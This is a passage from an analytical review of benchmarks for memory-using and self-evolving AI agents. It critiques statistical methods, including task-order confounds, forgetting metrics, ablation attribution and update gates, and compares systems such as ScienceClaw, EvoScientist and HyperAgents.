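With Hermes, all seven backbone models scored higher with persistence on. GPT-5.4 gained the most:

| Capability | GPT-5.4, off | GPT-5.4, on | Gap | Range of gaps, seven models |
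|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts and preferences | 0.48 | 0.85 | +0.37 | +0.23 to +0.37 |
| Reusing a procedure | 0.49 | 0.68 | +0.19 | +0.03 to +0.19 |
| Looking up stored evidence | 0.62 | 0.69 | +0.07 | +0.05 to +0.11 |
| Using updated information | 0.46 | 0.80 | +0.34 | +0.12 to +0.36 |
| Overall | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 | +0.13 to +0.24 |

The gains were smaller for procedures, which are probably the closest of the four to what a research agent needs to remember. In the third row, the designers put the evidence into the agent's memory beforehand, so those episodes test whether the agent looks it up rather than whether it learns.

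MiniMax-M2.7 had the smallest overall gap, but its gap was positive in 20 of the 26 families. If persistence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

The overall gap can hide large differences between frameworks. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13 overall. But nanobot gained 0.37 on updated information and only 0.06 on memory, while Hermes gained 0.12 on updated information and 0.26 on memory. A third framework, Agent-Zero, did worse with persistence on.

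A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. In one ablation, Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that makes it check its memory before answering questions that depend on earlier sessions. The gap rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but only because the score with persistence off fell more (from 0.53 to 0.38) than the score with persistence on (from 0.66 to 0.55). Developers should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

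For the same reason, the gap alone can't show whether Hermes+ is better than Hermes. Over three runs, the average gap was 0.15 for Hermes+ and 0.13 for Hermes, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With persistence on, the two agents had the same overall score, but Hermes+ used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Xue and colleagues also check the logs for signs that the agent stored, retrieved and applied the right information. Hermes got a "mechanism" score of 0.64 on this check, and nanobot got 0.57. But three of the score's five parts depend on correct answers or task scores, so the score is not independent evidence that the memory caused the gain.

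### Keeping files is not the same as learning

Turning persistence off removes everything the agent has kept, including files and old conversations. An agent may benefit from these without learning anything from them. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of keeping state from the effect of learning by using three conditions. "Reset" clears the agent's state before every task, "frozen" keeps it but disables learning updates after each task, and "evolving" allows the updates.

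With GPT-6.1 Terra, the OpenCode framework scored 45.3 out of 100 on knowledge tasks in the reset condition and 81.7 in the frozen condition. The 36-point gain came from keeping its files and context, without any learning updates.

Such comparisons can easily mislead, so it is useful to include an agent that can't learn as a check. A framework called DeepSeek Harness has no learning mechanism, yet it scored 72.9 on capability tasks in the frozen condition and 80.6 in the evolving condition. The 7.7-point difference must have a cause other than learning, such as chance or changes in the software between runs.

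### How an agent without memory can appear to learn

When researchers plot an agent's success over a stream of tasks, the curve can rise because the agent is learning or because the tasks are getting easier. They often describe a rising curve as learning.

In a hypothetical stream of 40 tasks, the hardest come first. An agent without memory solves 20% of the first ten tasks and 80% of the last ten. A second agent has a memory that adds nothing to its success rate at first and 15 percentage points by the end. The table shows both agents' expected success rates in the original order and averaged over many shuffled orders.

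| Tasks | Original order: no memory | Original order: memory | Shuffled: no memory | Shuffled: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 11–20 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 21–30 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 31–40 | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |

In the original order, the agent improves by 75 points with memory and by 60 points without it on the same tasks, so only 15 points come from the memory. Without the control, a developer might credit the memory with all 75.

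Shuffling spreads the easy tasks evenly across the stream, so the agent without memory stays at 50% and the curve for the agent with memory shows only the memory's effect. One shuffle is not enough, because a success rate based on ten tasks typically varies by about 15 points between shuffled runs. Averaging over ten orders reduces the variation to about five points. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that the 2024 benchmark StreamBench already tests agents in five shuffled orders.

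Their own results show how unstable progress curves can be. One framework's evolving version led its frozen version by 4.3 points after a quarter of the stream, trailed by 4.7 halfway through and led by 1.2 at the end. Each figure covers a different set of tasks, so the changes may have little to do with learning or forgetting.

### Task order and failed attempts

The order of tasks can also change how useful a memory is. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) measures this by turning existing test sets into streams of tasks. After each task, the agent finds out whether it succeeded and can store the attempt. This benchmark is unrelated to EvoScientist's memory tool of the same name.

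They compared three kinds of memory on simulated household tasks and science experiments. ExpRecent shows the model its most recent attempts, and ExpRAG shows it the most similar ones. ReMem also lets the model discard unhelpful attempts before it acts. Their average success rates were:

| Memory | Easy tasks first | Hard tasks first |
|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 57% | 60% |
| ExpRAG | 57% | 69% |
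| ReMem | 77% | 81% |

An agent without memory would have the same expected average in both orders because the tasks are the same, so ExpRAG's 12-point difference must come from the effect of order on its memory, or from chance. If the task results were independent, ExpRAG's difference would be nearly three standard errors and ReMem's four-point difference would be about one. But a good example stored early can help with many later tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

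Wei and colleagues suggest that solutions to hard tasks are more useful later. This is plausible, but two orders are too few to test it. They also report only one baseline score and use it for both orders.

Storing failed attempts can make an agent's memory less useful. When the researchers kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate fell from 60% to 52% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 56% to 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt labels each attempt as a success or a failure, but this evidently didn't prevent the drop. EvoScientist's approach of recording the likely cause of a failure may work better, though this experiment did not test it.

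Wei and colleagues conclude that ReMem is robust to stored failures because it can discard them, though the evidence is mixed. Its success rate rose from 77% to 81% with Claude but fell from 62% to 54% with Gemini.

### Transfer and forgetting

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on tasks the agent has not yet seen, while backward transfer is the effect of later experience on tasks it has already attempted. Forgetting is the loss of an ability the agent once had. PAST-Bench's gap mainly measures forward transfer, from learning episodes to evaluation episodes.

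Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, measure the other two by retesting the agent on old tasks with later versions of its memory. Let *x*_τ be task number τ in a stream of *T* tasks, and *M*_τ the memory available when the agent first attempts it. Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After *t* further updates, backward transfer and forgetting are

$$\text{BWT}(t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\text{Acc}(x_\tau;M_{\tau+t})-\text{Acc}(x_\tau;M_\tau)\right],$$

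$$F(t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\max_{\tau\le\tau'\le\tau+t}\text{Acc}(x_\tau;M_{\tau'})-\text{Acc}(x_\tau;M_{\tau+t})\right].$$

Suppose an agent fails a task, solves it after 10 updates and fails it again after 20. Backward transfer on this task is then 0, because the agent also failed it at the start, but forgetting is 1.

Dong and colleagues also tested each final memory on held-out tasks. The next table shows results on APIBench, where the model must choose the right programming interface for a request. The backbone model was Qwen3-8B.

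| Memory | Success on the stream | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| G-Memory | 80.8% | 67.5% |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 70.6% | 66.7% |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts | 82.0% | 73.3% |

G-Memory's 16-point advantage on the stream disappeared on the held-out tasks. With 120 held-out tasks, each score has a standard error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the disappearance of an advantage that large. But the held-out tasks came from a different part of the dataset, which may explain some of the drop.

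The two ExpeL rows show how much extra attempts can inflate a result. ExpeL gained 6.1 points on the stream with one attempt per task and 17.5 with up to three. Token use also differed between methods, with G-Memory using about 13 times as many tokens as the agent without memory.

Measured forgetting generally increased with the number of updates, and Dong and colleagues conclude that new entries interfere with older ones. Some of this increase may be due to chance, because the formula compares the best of several results with the last one. For example, an agent with no memory that solves a task half the time at random has an expected forgetting score of 0.25 with two tests and 0.47 with five.

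A control agent that stores nothing can reveal this problem. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) included one in a set of simulated trading tasks. They tested each agent on a skill, gave it three unrelated learning tasks and then repeated the test. The control agent did worse the second time in 23.6% of cases. SkillOpt, which keeps a written skill document, did worse in 20.8% of cases. Its average loss in those cases was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the control, so counting declines alone would have missed its larger losses.

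### Rules that become outdated

Lin and colleagues also test whether the agent can give up what it has learned. The agent completes three learning episodes in which the market follows one rule, then two in which the market follows the opposite rule. The researchers save a frozen copy of the agent's memory after the third, fourth and fifth episodes, and test each copy on the same hidden episode, which follows the new rule.

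If *Y*₃ and *Y*₅ are the scores after the third and fifth episodes, the revision gain after two updates is

$$\text{REV}_2=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y_5-Y_3)-(Y_5^{\text{control}}-Y_3^{\text{control}})\right].$$

The control is the agent that stores nothing. Subtracting its change removes differences that would have occurred without any learning.

The next table compares revision gains with gains on new tasks similar to those in training. The gains on new tasks come from separate streams in which the rule did not change. All figures are differences from the control, in points on the benchmark's scale.

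| Method | New tasks, unchanged rule | Revision after one update | Revision after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | +0.47 | +0.72 |
| Consolidated Memory | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.67 | +0.28 |

Single-Evidence Memory can replace a rule after one episode, while Consolidated Memory normally requires two episodes that agree. Replacing rules quickly should help when the market really changes, but it also lets a single unusual episode overwrite a good rule. The first two rows fit this explanation. SkillBoost, which tests revised skill documents before saving one, did best on new tasks but kept less than half of its revision gain after the second update.

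None of the revision gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking may be due to chance. The test also gave the agents only two episodes to notice the change, so it is weak evidence that they can't revise their rules.

In PAST-Bench, by contrast, persistence helped all seven models use updated information. Its tasks are easier in one important respect, because a message states the correction, whereas in the trading tasks the agent has to work out from its own results that the rule has changed.

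## ScienceClaw-Eval: success rates over seven rounds of updates

ScienceClaw-Eval, released in October 2026, tests frozen copies of an agent on new tasks in 23 academic disciplines. PAST-Bench and the trading tasks do the same to test memory in office work and simulated markets. *ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark and an agent also called ScienceClaw. Over seven rounds of updates, the agent's success rate on unfamiliar datasets rose from 77.72% to 91.30%, while a copy without updates stayed at 77.72%.

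The updates therefore probably helped, but a stronger language model wrote them for the weaker one that does the tasks. When the weaker model wrote its own updates, the gain was 5.50 points instead of 13.59, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from experience.

### Tasks and test sets

Each discipline has one type of task, built on public datasets. In commerce, for example, the agent forecasts tourism figures for the next 24 months, and in law, it rates how relevant each passage of a contract is to a given statement. The tasks are well-defined problems in prediction, programming or classification, so the agent doesn't have to choose a research question or write a paper.

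The agent works on 16 cases at a time, such as 16 tourism series. Zhang and colleagues call each batch an episode and divide the episodes of a discipline into separate sets:

| Set | Episodes per discipline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source tasks | 7, one per round | the agent learns from them |
| Validation tasks | 2 | decide whether the agent keeps an update |
| Same-dataset test | 4 (64 cases) | measures success on new cases from the same dataset |
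| Cross-dataset test | 4 (64 cases) | measures success on another dataset in the same discipline |

The last set differs more from the source tasks in some fields than in others. In commerce, the agent learns from monthly tourism figures and then has to forecast quarterly ones. In computing, it learns from short programming exercises and then has to fix bugs in real software projects.

### How a forecast error becomes a pass

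The disciplines use different metrics, so the benchmark converts every result into a pass or a fail. To pass, a result must beat a simple reference method by a fixed margin and satisfy constraints, such as using the right units. The agent's workflow must also give the same result when rerun from a clean start.

The macro success rate is the average of the success rates in the 23 disciplines:

$$\text{MacroSR} = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{d=1}^{23}\frac{\text{passes in discipline } d}{\text{cases in discipline } d}.$$

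The cross-dataset test has 64 cases in each discipline, so the average success rate across disciplines equals the share of all 1,472 cases that pass. The number of cases ScienceClaw passed rose from 1,144 to 1,344.

For tourism, the reference method repeats the figure from the same season of the previous year, and the agent's error must be at least 5% lower to pass. On the monthly dataset, the reference has an average error of 1.631, which would put the threshold at 1.549. In the same-dataset test, the frozen agent had an error of 1.601 and ScienceClaw 1.465. ScienceClaw's error was only 8.5% lower, but a reduction of that size can turn many fails into passes if it brings the error below the threshold.

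Beating a simple reference is much easier than matching an expert, so a success rate of 91.30% doesn't mean the agent can do 91% of the work in these fields. On the software bugs, where partial success doesn't count, ScienceClaw fixed 29 of 64, compared with 24 for the frozen agent.

Zhang and colleagues had reviewers with doctorates check 40 verdicts by the automatic grader in four disciplines. The reviewers agreed with 37. In the other three cases, they accepted work that the grader had failed for narrowly missing the threshold.

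### What an update has to pass

ScienceClaw can change two parts of its harness, the skills and the operators. Skills are written instructions, and operators are reusable pieces of code with defined inputs and outputs. The backbone model, Qwen3.5-27B, stays the same.

Suppose that the agent's tourism forecast fails because its code ignores seasonal patterns. The agent corrects the code and passes. The correction then goes through an "update gate":

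1. The system collects the edits between the last failed version and the successful one. Changes in strategy become a skill, and new code becomes an operator.
2. It runs the operator on the recorded inputs and checks that the outputs match.
3. The updated agent attempts the source task again from a clean start. It has to pass and to use the new skill and operator.
4. The updated agent attempts the validation tasks. Its success rate has to rise, or stay the same while its average score rises by at least 0.02. It must not violate any constraint that the old version satisfied, and its costs must stay within a limit.
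5. At least two validation episodes have to improve, and no more than one may get worse.

If the update fails any of these checks, the agent keeps its old version.

The last check reduces the chance of accepting a useless update by luck. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a useless update has a 10% chance of appearing to improve each of two validation episodes and a 10% chance of appearing to harm it. The check lowers the chance that the gate accepts this update from 17% to 1%. But it also blocks some good updates. For an update with a 50% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of harming it, the chance of acceptance falls from 65% to 25%.

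Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a gate to an agent in their trading tasks. The rate of harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. Validation results agreed with performance on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, with or without the gate. The gate made the agent more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates rather than by selecting the good ones.

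Updates that pass a gate also may not help on new tasks. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), a revised skill did better than the original in validation for 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, but only nine of those 11 revised skills also did better on the test set.

### Results on other datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared ScienceClaw with several other evolving systems, including EvoScientist and EvoMaster, which changes its own programs and memory. In the main comparison, Qwen3.5-27B did the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the updates for every system. The table shows success rates in the cross-dataset test.

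| System | Start | After round 3 | After round 7 | Gain in points | Updates accepted, of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 77.72% | 77.72% | 77.72% | 0 | none |
| EvoScientist | 77.72% | 82.34% | 86.35% | 8.63 | 56 |
| EvoMaster | 77.72% | 82.88% | 87.50% | 9.78 | 63 |
| ScienceClaw | 77.72% | 82.47% | 91.30% | 13.59 | 70 |

This is a much better test than the one in EvoScientist's own paper. All the systems had the same source tasks, tools and update budget, and the frozen agent was evaluated on the same test sets. The test sets were not used to choose updates, so the gain can't come from solving the same tasks a second time.

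ScienceClaw's lead also doesn't seem to come from higher spending. EvoMaster cost 1.37 times as much per point gained, which works out to almost the same total cost. EvoScientist's total cost was about 19% higher than ScienceClaw's.

The team that built ScienceClaw also built the benchmark and the adapters that connect the rival systems to it. EvoScientist is designed to propose and test new ideas in AI research, not to forecast tourism or rate passages in contracts. It might do better on tasks closer to its purpose, or with an adapter written by its own developers.

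ScienceClaw had the best score in all 23 disciplines on both test sets. Some of these wins were narrow, such as 29 software bugs against 28 for the next best systems. Surprisingly, chance didn't reverse any of the 46 results. Repeating the experiment would show whether the pattern holds.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they report only final snapshots and that broader claims need repeated runs. The frozen agent's constant score doesn't show that results are stable, because the software stored the model's answers and reused them for repeated prompts. A second run of all seven rounds could lead ScienceClaw to different repairs and accepted updates.

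The published standard error of a difference between two systems is at most 1.84 points. It covers only the choice of test cases and assumes that all 1,472 cases are independent. But the 16 cases in an episode share one workflow, so a single programming mistake can make all of them fail. If every episode passed or failed as a whole, there would be only 92 independent results. ScienceClaw's gain over the frozen agent would then be about 2.6 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be chance, but its 3.80-point lead over EvoMaster would be less than one standard error. The true uncertainty from the choice of cases lies between the values for fully independent cases and for episodes that pass or fail as a whole.

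### Transfer and forgetting

To measure forgetting, Zhang and colleagues retested the agent on its earlier source tasks. ScienceClaw's scores fell by 0.13 points on average and by 0.51 at most, compared with 0.33 and 1.05 for EvoMaster. Backward transfer was 3.66 points, so later updates generally helped with earlier tasks.

Forward transfer averaged 4.20 points, but this includes gains within the same field. The researchers grouped the disciplines into five families, such as life and health sciences or humanities and law. They let the agent learn from one family at a time and tested it on all five. It gained an average of 14.69 points in the family it had learned from and only 1.58 in the others.

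Transfer between families was mostly positive, with gains in 18 of 20 pairs, and was largest between related fields. But it may not have improved the final result. Agents that learned only from their own family gained an average of 14.8 points, weighted by number of disciplines, while the agent that learned from all five families gained 13.59. The difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that ScienceClaw's updates were mostly useful within a field.

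### Why the ablation losses add up to 457%

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of ScienceClaw one at a time and measured how much of its gain over the frozen agent remained. They used each discipline's own metric and averaged over both test sets.

| Part removed | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|
| Selection among updates on same-dataset tasks | 14.9% |
| Scientific constraints during learning | 46.4% |
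| Component for transfer to other datasets | 48.9% |
| Requirement to reproduce the repair on the source task | 54.9% |
| Independent validation | 58.5% |
| Updates to operators | 58.7% |
| Link between new skills and operators | 59.8% |
| Memory across tasks | 65.5% |
| Updates to skills | 67.6% |
| Updates to workflow templates | 67.9% |

Removing selection loses 85.1% of the gain, and removing the constraints loses 53.6%. The losses from all ten removals add up to about 457%, so they can't be separate shares of the gain.

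Losses can exceed 100% in total when components depend on each other. Suppose that an agent has a success rate of 70% and that a new skill and a new operator together raise it to 80%. The table shows two ways in which this could happen:

| Version of the agent | If the skill and operator need each other | If either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 70% |
| Skill only | 70% | 80% |
| Operator only | 70% | 80% |
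| Both | 80% | 80% |

If the operator and the instructions each work only with the other, removing either one loses the whole 10-point gain, so the two losses add up to 200% of it. If either one alone produces the full gain, removing one loses nothing, so the losses add up to zero even though the two components together are responsible for the entire gain.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case of this redundancy, where every agent in a team has an identical copy. Removing any one agent has no effect, so they all appear worthless. Epidemiologists have the opposite problem with diseases that have several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates for five risk factors, including smoking and alcohol, whose shares of deaths from oesophageal cancer add up to 115.8%.

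The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total gain. Each component's share is the gain from adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the components. In both columns of the example, the skill and the operator would each get five points.

This requires testing every combination of components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of an agent's five components. In one set of experiments, access to tools was by far the most valuable component, while planning instructions made the agent worse on average. Ten components would require 1,024 versions, and each version of ScienceClaw would need its own seven rounds of learning.

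Removing one component at a time can still show what the final agent depends on. The most striking result came from removing the component for transfer to other datasets, which Zhang and colleagues call a "preregistered robustness pack". This lowered scores by only 0.91% in the same-dataset test but by 13.09% in the cross-dataset test. The frozen agent scored 15.68% below the full system in the cross-dataset test, so only about a sixth of the gain there remained without the pack. If the researchers fixed the pack's contents in advance, as "preregistered" suggests, much of the improvement on other datasets depended on something the agent did not learn from its source tasks.

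### Experience or help from a stronger model

Two variants of ScienceClaw show how much success rates depend on the model that writes the updates. In one, Qwen wrote its own updates. In the other, RuleEvo, fixed rules turned the recorded repairs into updates without a language model. The success rates are again from the cross-dataset test after seven rounds.

| Writer of the updates | With records of earlier attempts | Without records |
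|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 81.32% (+3.60) | not possible |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.22% (+5.50) | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.30% (+13.59) | not tested |

About 60% of ScienceClaw's gain disappeared when Qwen replaced GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 is better at working out from Qwen's attempts what went wrong and how to avoid it, in which case the agent would still be learning from experience. But GPT-5.4 may also add knowledge it already had, such as which forecasting method suits seasonal data, and it could have given that advice without seeing any of the attempts.

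The evaluation lacks a test in which GPT-5.4 receives the task descriptions and tools but no records of earlier attempts, and its updates go through the same gate. If the success rate still rose by about 13 points, experience would have contributed very little, whereas a rise of only two points would mean that most of the gain depends on experience. Measuring how well GPT-5.4 solves the tasks itself would also show how much knowledge it could pass on.

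RuleEvo provides the clearest evidence of learning from experience, because its updates come directly from recorded repairs. But its gain of 3.60 points is modest and could be due to chance if cases in the same episode tend to pass or fail together.

ScienceClaw and the rival evolving systems were compared with GPT-5.4 writing the updates for all of them, so the stronger updater gave none of them an advantage. But the choice of updater appears to matter at least as much as the mechanism, since ScienceClaw gained less with Qwen writing the updates than EvoScientist did with GPT-5.4.

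In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) included a control similar to the missing one. They compared skills that their system improved over many attempts with skills that a language model wrote in a single attempt. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks, which cover questions about documents, spreadsheets, mathematics and simulated household tasks.

| Model doing the tasks | No skill | Skill written in one go | Skill improved through experience |
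|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 30.7 | 44.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 82.3 |

The skill written in one go provided about half of the total gain for the small GPT-5.4-nano and about a third for GPT-5.5. The share also depended on the task. With GPT-5.5, that skill accounted for 10.8 of the 12.4 points gained on questions about document images, but only 1.4 of the 38.9 on spreadsheets. A similar control in ScienceClaw-Eval might therefore give very different results for law and commerce.

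A large gain does not always require a stronger updater. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to do the tasks and to write the lessons, so that knowledge could not pass from a stronger model to a weaker one. The agent's average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, still rose from 42.4 to 59.4. Using stronger models to analyse the attempts brought only modest further gains. ScienceClaw's heavy dependence on GPT-5.4 may therefore be specific to its tasks or due to Qwen's weakness at writing updates.

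Even when one model does everything, it can improve its instructions by revising them, without learning from experience. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) isolates this effect by having models rewrite a skill for up to 30 rounds, given only the skill's text and a one-sentence topic. Running this procedure on ScienceClaw-Eval with Qwen and GPT-5.4 would fill the two untested cells in the table.

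## RecurSciBench: agents tested on new tasks before and after evolution

RecurSciBench, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, tests four evolving systems from other groups, all running on the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Each system learns from one set of scientific tasks, and then its original and evolved versions attempt the same 20 new ones. ScienceClaw's reported gains are harder to interpret because the team that reported them had built both the agent and the benchmark, and a stronger model wrote the agent's updates. RecurSciBench avoids both problems.

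The results were much less favourable to evolution. Of 24 evolved agents, 12 did better than the original on average and 12 did worse. None of these changes was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

### How four agents turn a dataset into tasks

AI agents running on GLM-5.3, a model from the same family, build the tasks entirely on their own from raw scientific datasets. A profiling agent first records what was measured and in which units, how the observations depend on one another, and where each value came from.

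A design agent then plans two related tasks. The modelling task is to make predictions, such as future surface water or the missing parts of a spectrum. The data analysis task is to answer a narrower question about the same data, such as how uncertain the measurements are. The design agent also decides which observations to hide for testing. If the goal is to make predictions for new patients, it should hide all recordings from the test patients, because an agent that has seen some of a patient's recordings can predict the rest more easily.

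A third agent writes the instructions and the scoring program. It uses only the modelling task's public training data for the analysis task, so the analysis task can't reveal hidden answers.

A review agent then runs four execution checks:

- The instructions, data and scoring agree with the plan.
- The public files contain no hidden answers.
- A reference solution runs on the permitted inputs and gets a score.
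- The scorer responds as it should to correct, incorrect and badly formatted submissions.

If a task passes, the review agent checks its scientific validity. The target must represent the quantity of interest, the inputs must belong to the right objects and be available at the time of the prediction, and the hidden data and metric must suit the goal. To test the last requirement, the agent tries plausible but scientifically wrong answers, as well as valid alternatives to the reference solution. Such a test might have caught the transaction-scheduling evaluator that accepted three transactions out of 300.

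Failed tasks go back for repair, and the system rejects a pair that still fails after a fixed number of rounds. The process produced 58 task families. Agents evolve on 38 of them, each of which has a modelling task and an analysis task. The other 20 supply the held-out modelling tasks, five each from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and Earth and space sciences.

Xu and colleagues do not report a review by human scientists, so the tasks' validity depends on GLM-5.3's judgement. But generating tasks this way takes far less expert time than checking them by hand, as in PaperBenchX.

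### The five parts of an agent's state

Xu and colleagues describe an agent after *t* updates as

$$A^t = (R_t, M_t, H_t, I_t, \theta_t).$$

*R* stands for stored solutions and code for particular tasks, *M* for memory, and *H* for the harness. *I* is the improvement strategy, the procedure that generates updates, and θ is the backbone model's weights, which stayed fixed. All four systems can store solutions. They differ in what else they can change, and in how often they learn their score on the hidden answers of a source task (a task they evolve on):

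| System | Memory | Harness | Improvement strategy | Scores received per source task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | yes | yes | no | none |
| SIA-H | no | yes | no | 2 |
| HyperAgents | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | yes | no | no | up to 5 |

The EvoScientist version tested is the released software, not the system described in its paper, and includes a tool for writing and maintaining skills. SIA-H is SIA with weight updates turned off. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes a system that has a structured memory and is designed for long research projects. In this test, the system stores records of its experiments and retrieves them when generating ideas for later tasks.

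Each system evolved six times, always starting from its initial state: once on all 38 modelling tasks, once on all 38 analysis tasks, and once on the modelling tasks of each of the four fields. The researchers froze the resulting 24 evolved states and ran separate copies of the initial and evolved agents on every test task, with up to three valid runs each. An agent had six hours, one graphics processor and no internet access, and nothing it learned on one test task carried over to another.

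### The normalised score

The tasks use different metrics, so the benchmark compares an agent's error with that of the reference solution. If *m* is the agent's result, *m*_ref the reference solution's result and *o* the best possible value of the metric, the errors are *e* = |*m* − *o*| and *e*_ref = |*m*_ref − *o*|. The normalised score is

$$q = \frac{e_{\text{ref}}}{e_{\text{ref}}+e}.$$

An agent with the same error as the reference solution scores 0.5. Half the error gives 0.67, and a perfect result gives 1. The average over an agent's runs on task *i* is its task score, *S*ᵢ⁰ before evolution and *S*ᵢ* after it. The evolution gain over *N* tasks is

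$$\text{gain} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{S_i^*}{S_i^0}-1\right).$$

All four systems started with an average score between 0.49 and 0.52, so they were already about as good as the reference solutions. In this range, a 2% higher score means a roughly 4% smaller error, because the first formula can be rearranged to *e*/*e*_ref = (1 − *q*)/*q*, which falls from 1 to 0.49/0.51 = 0.96 when the score rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

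The best possible value may also be unattainable. If 90% of the reference solution's error comes from measurement noise that no model can predict, even an ideal model would score only 1/1.9 = 0.526, or 5% above the reference. A gain of 2% would then be a large part of what is achievable. Xu and colleagues do not estimate how much of the error is avoidable, so it is hard to tell whether gains are small because the agents learned little or because little improvement was possible.

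### Why the average can rise while most tasks get worse

After evolving on chemistry tasks, EvoScientist had an overall gain of 2.24%, although it improved on only eight test tasks and got worse on 12. This can happen if the improvements are large enough to outweigh the declines.

A rise also produces a larger percentage change than the reverse fall. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is 25%, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is only 20%. Two such tasks would show an average gain of 2.5% with no change in their mean score. For example, the same EvoScientist state had an evolution gain of +0.21% on the chemistry tasks, although its mean score there fell slightly, from 0.5008 to 0.5001.

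For the same reason, chance variation can look like a small improvement. If the original agent had bad luck on one task and good luck on another, the percentage rise on the first tends to be larger than the percentage fall on the second. The variation in scores between runs suggests that an update with no effect would show an average gain of roughly 0.2–0.6%, depending on the system. Comparing the mean scores directly avoids this bias.

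### Half of the evolved agents did worse

The table shows the overall evolution gain for each system and source of experience.

| Source tasks | EvoScientist | SIA-H | HyperAgents | InternAgent-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All analysis tasks | +1.13% | −2.74% | +0.55% | −0.13% |
| All modelling tasks | +1.42% | −3.34% | −1.64% | +1.05% |
| Physics modelling | +0.39% | −0.46% | +1.68% | +1.15% |
| Life sciences modelling | +1.44% | −0.68% | −2.48% | +2.62% |
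| Earth and space modelling | +0.75% | −0.77% | −0.30% | −0.37% |
| Chemistry modelling | +2.24% | −1.65% | −1.61% | +1.18% |

EvoScientist improved in all six cases and SIA-H declined in all six. Xu and colleagues take SIA-H's result as a sign that what it learned generalises poorly.

The contrast is much weaker on individual tasks. EvoScientist's evolved versions beat the original in 54 of 120 task comparisons, and SIA-H's did so in 56 of 118, as two comparisons had no valid run. SIA-H improved slightly more often, but its losses were larger.

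Six results with the same sign are also less convincing than they look, because all six comparisons for a system use the same initial score. If the original agent had an unlucky set of runs, every evolved version will seem better. EvoScientist's evolved versions averaged 0.510, compared with 0.505 for the original, a difference of about 0.8 standard errors. SIA-H's original version scored 0.518 overall, the highest of any agent in the study, which may have been partly luck. Its evolved versions averaged 0.509, about 1.6 standard errors lower.

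### Which changes are larger than the noise

Xu and colleagues publish a standard error for every mean score, based on the variation between repeated test runs. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For EvoScientist after the analysis tasks, this is

$$\sqrt{0.0058^2+0.0035^2}=0.0068.$$

The score rose by 0.0037, about half a standard error. None of the 24 changes in overall mean score reached two standard errors. The largest was 1.8 standard errors, a decline by SIA-H after the analysis tasks.

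Some changes within a single field were clearer:

| Comparison | Before | After | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist, all fields, after analysis tasks | 0.5053 ± 0.0058 | 0.5090 ± 0.0035 | +0.5 |
| EvoScientist, physics, after chemistry tasks | 0.5050 ± 0.0125 | 0.5411 ± 0.0111 | +2.2 |
| HyperAgents, life sciences, after physics tasks | 0.4993 ± 0.0030 | 0.4808 ± 0.0019 | −5.2 |

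EvoScientist's gain of 2.2 standard errors in physics would usually be significant as a single planned comparison, but it is not significant after a common correction for multiple comparisons. Testing 24 evolved states in four fields makes 96 comparisons. Eight of these exceeded two standard errors, and four or five would have done so even if evolution had no effect. The correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a change has to exceed about 3.5 standard errors to be significant.

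HyperAgents' decline in the life sciences is well above two standard errors. Its score fell by less than 4%, but its repeated runs on those tasks gave very similar results, so even a small change is detectable. The lower score corresponds to an error about 8% larger. Six of the eight changes above two standard errors were declines in the life sciences by either HyperAgents or EvoScientist, though these six are not independent because they share initial scores.

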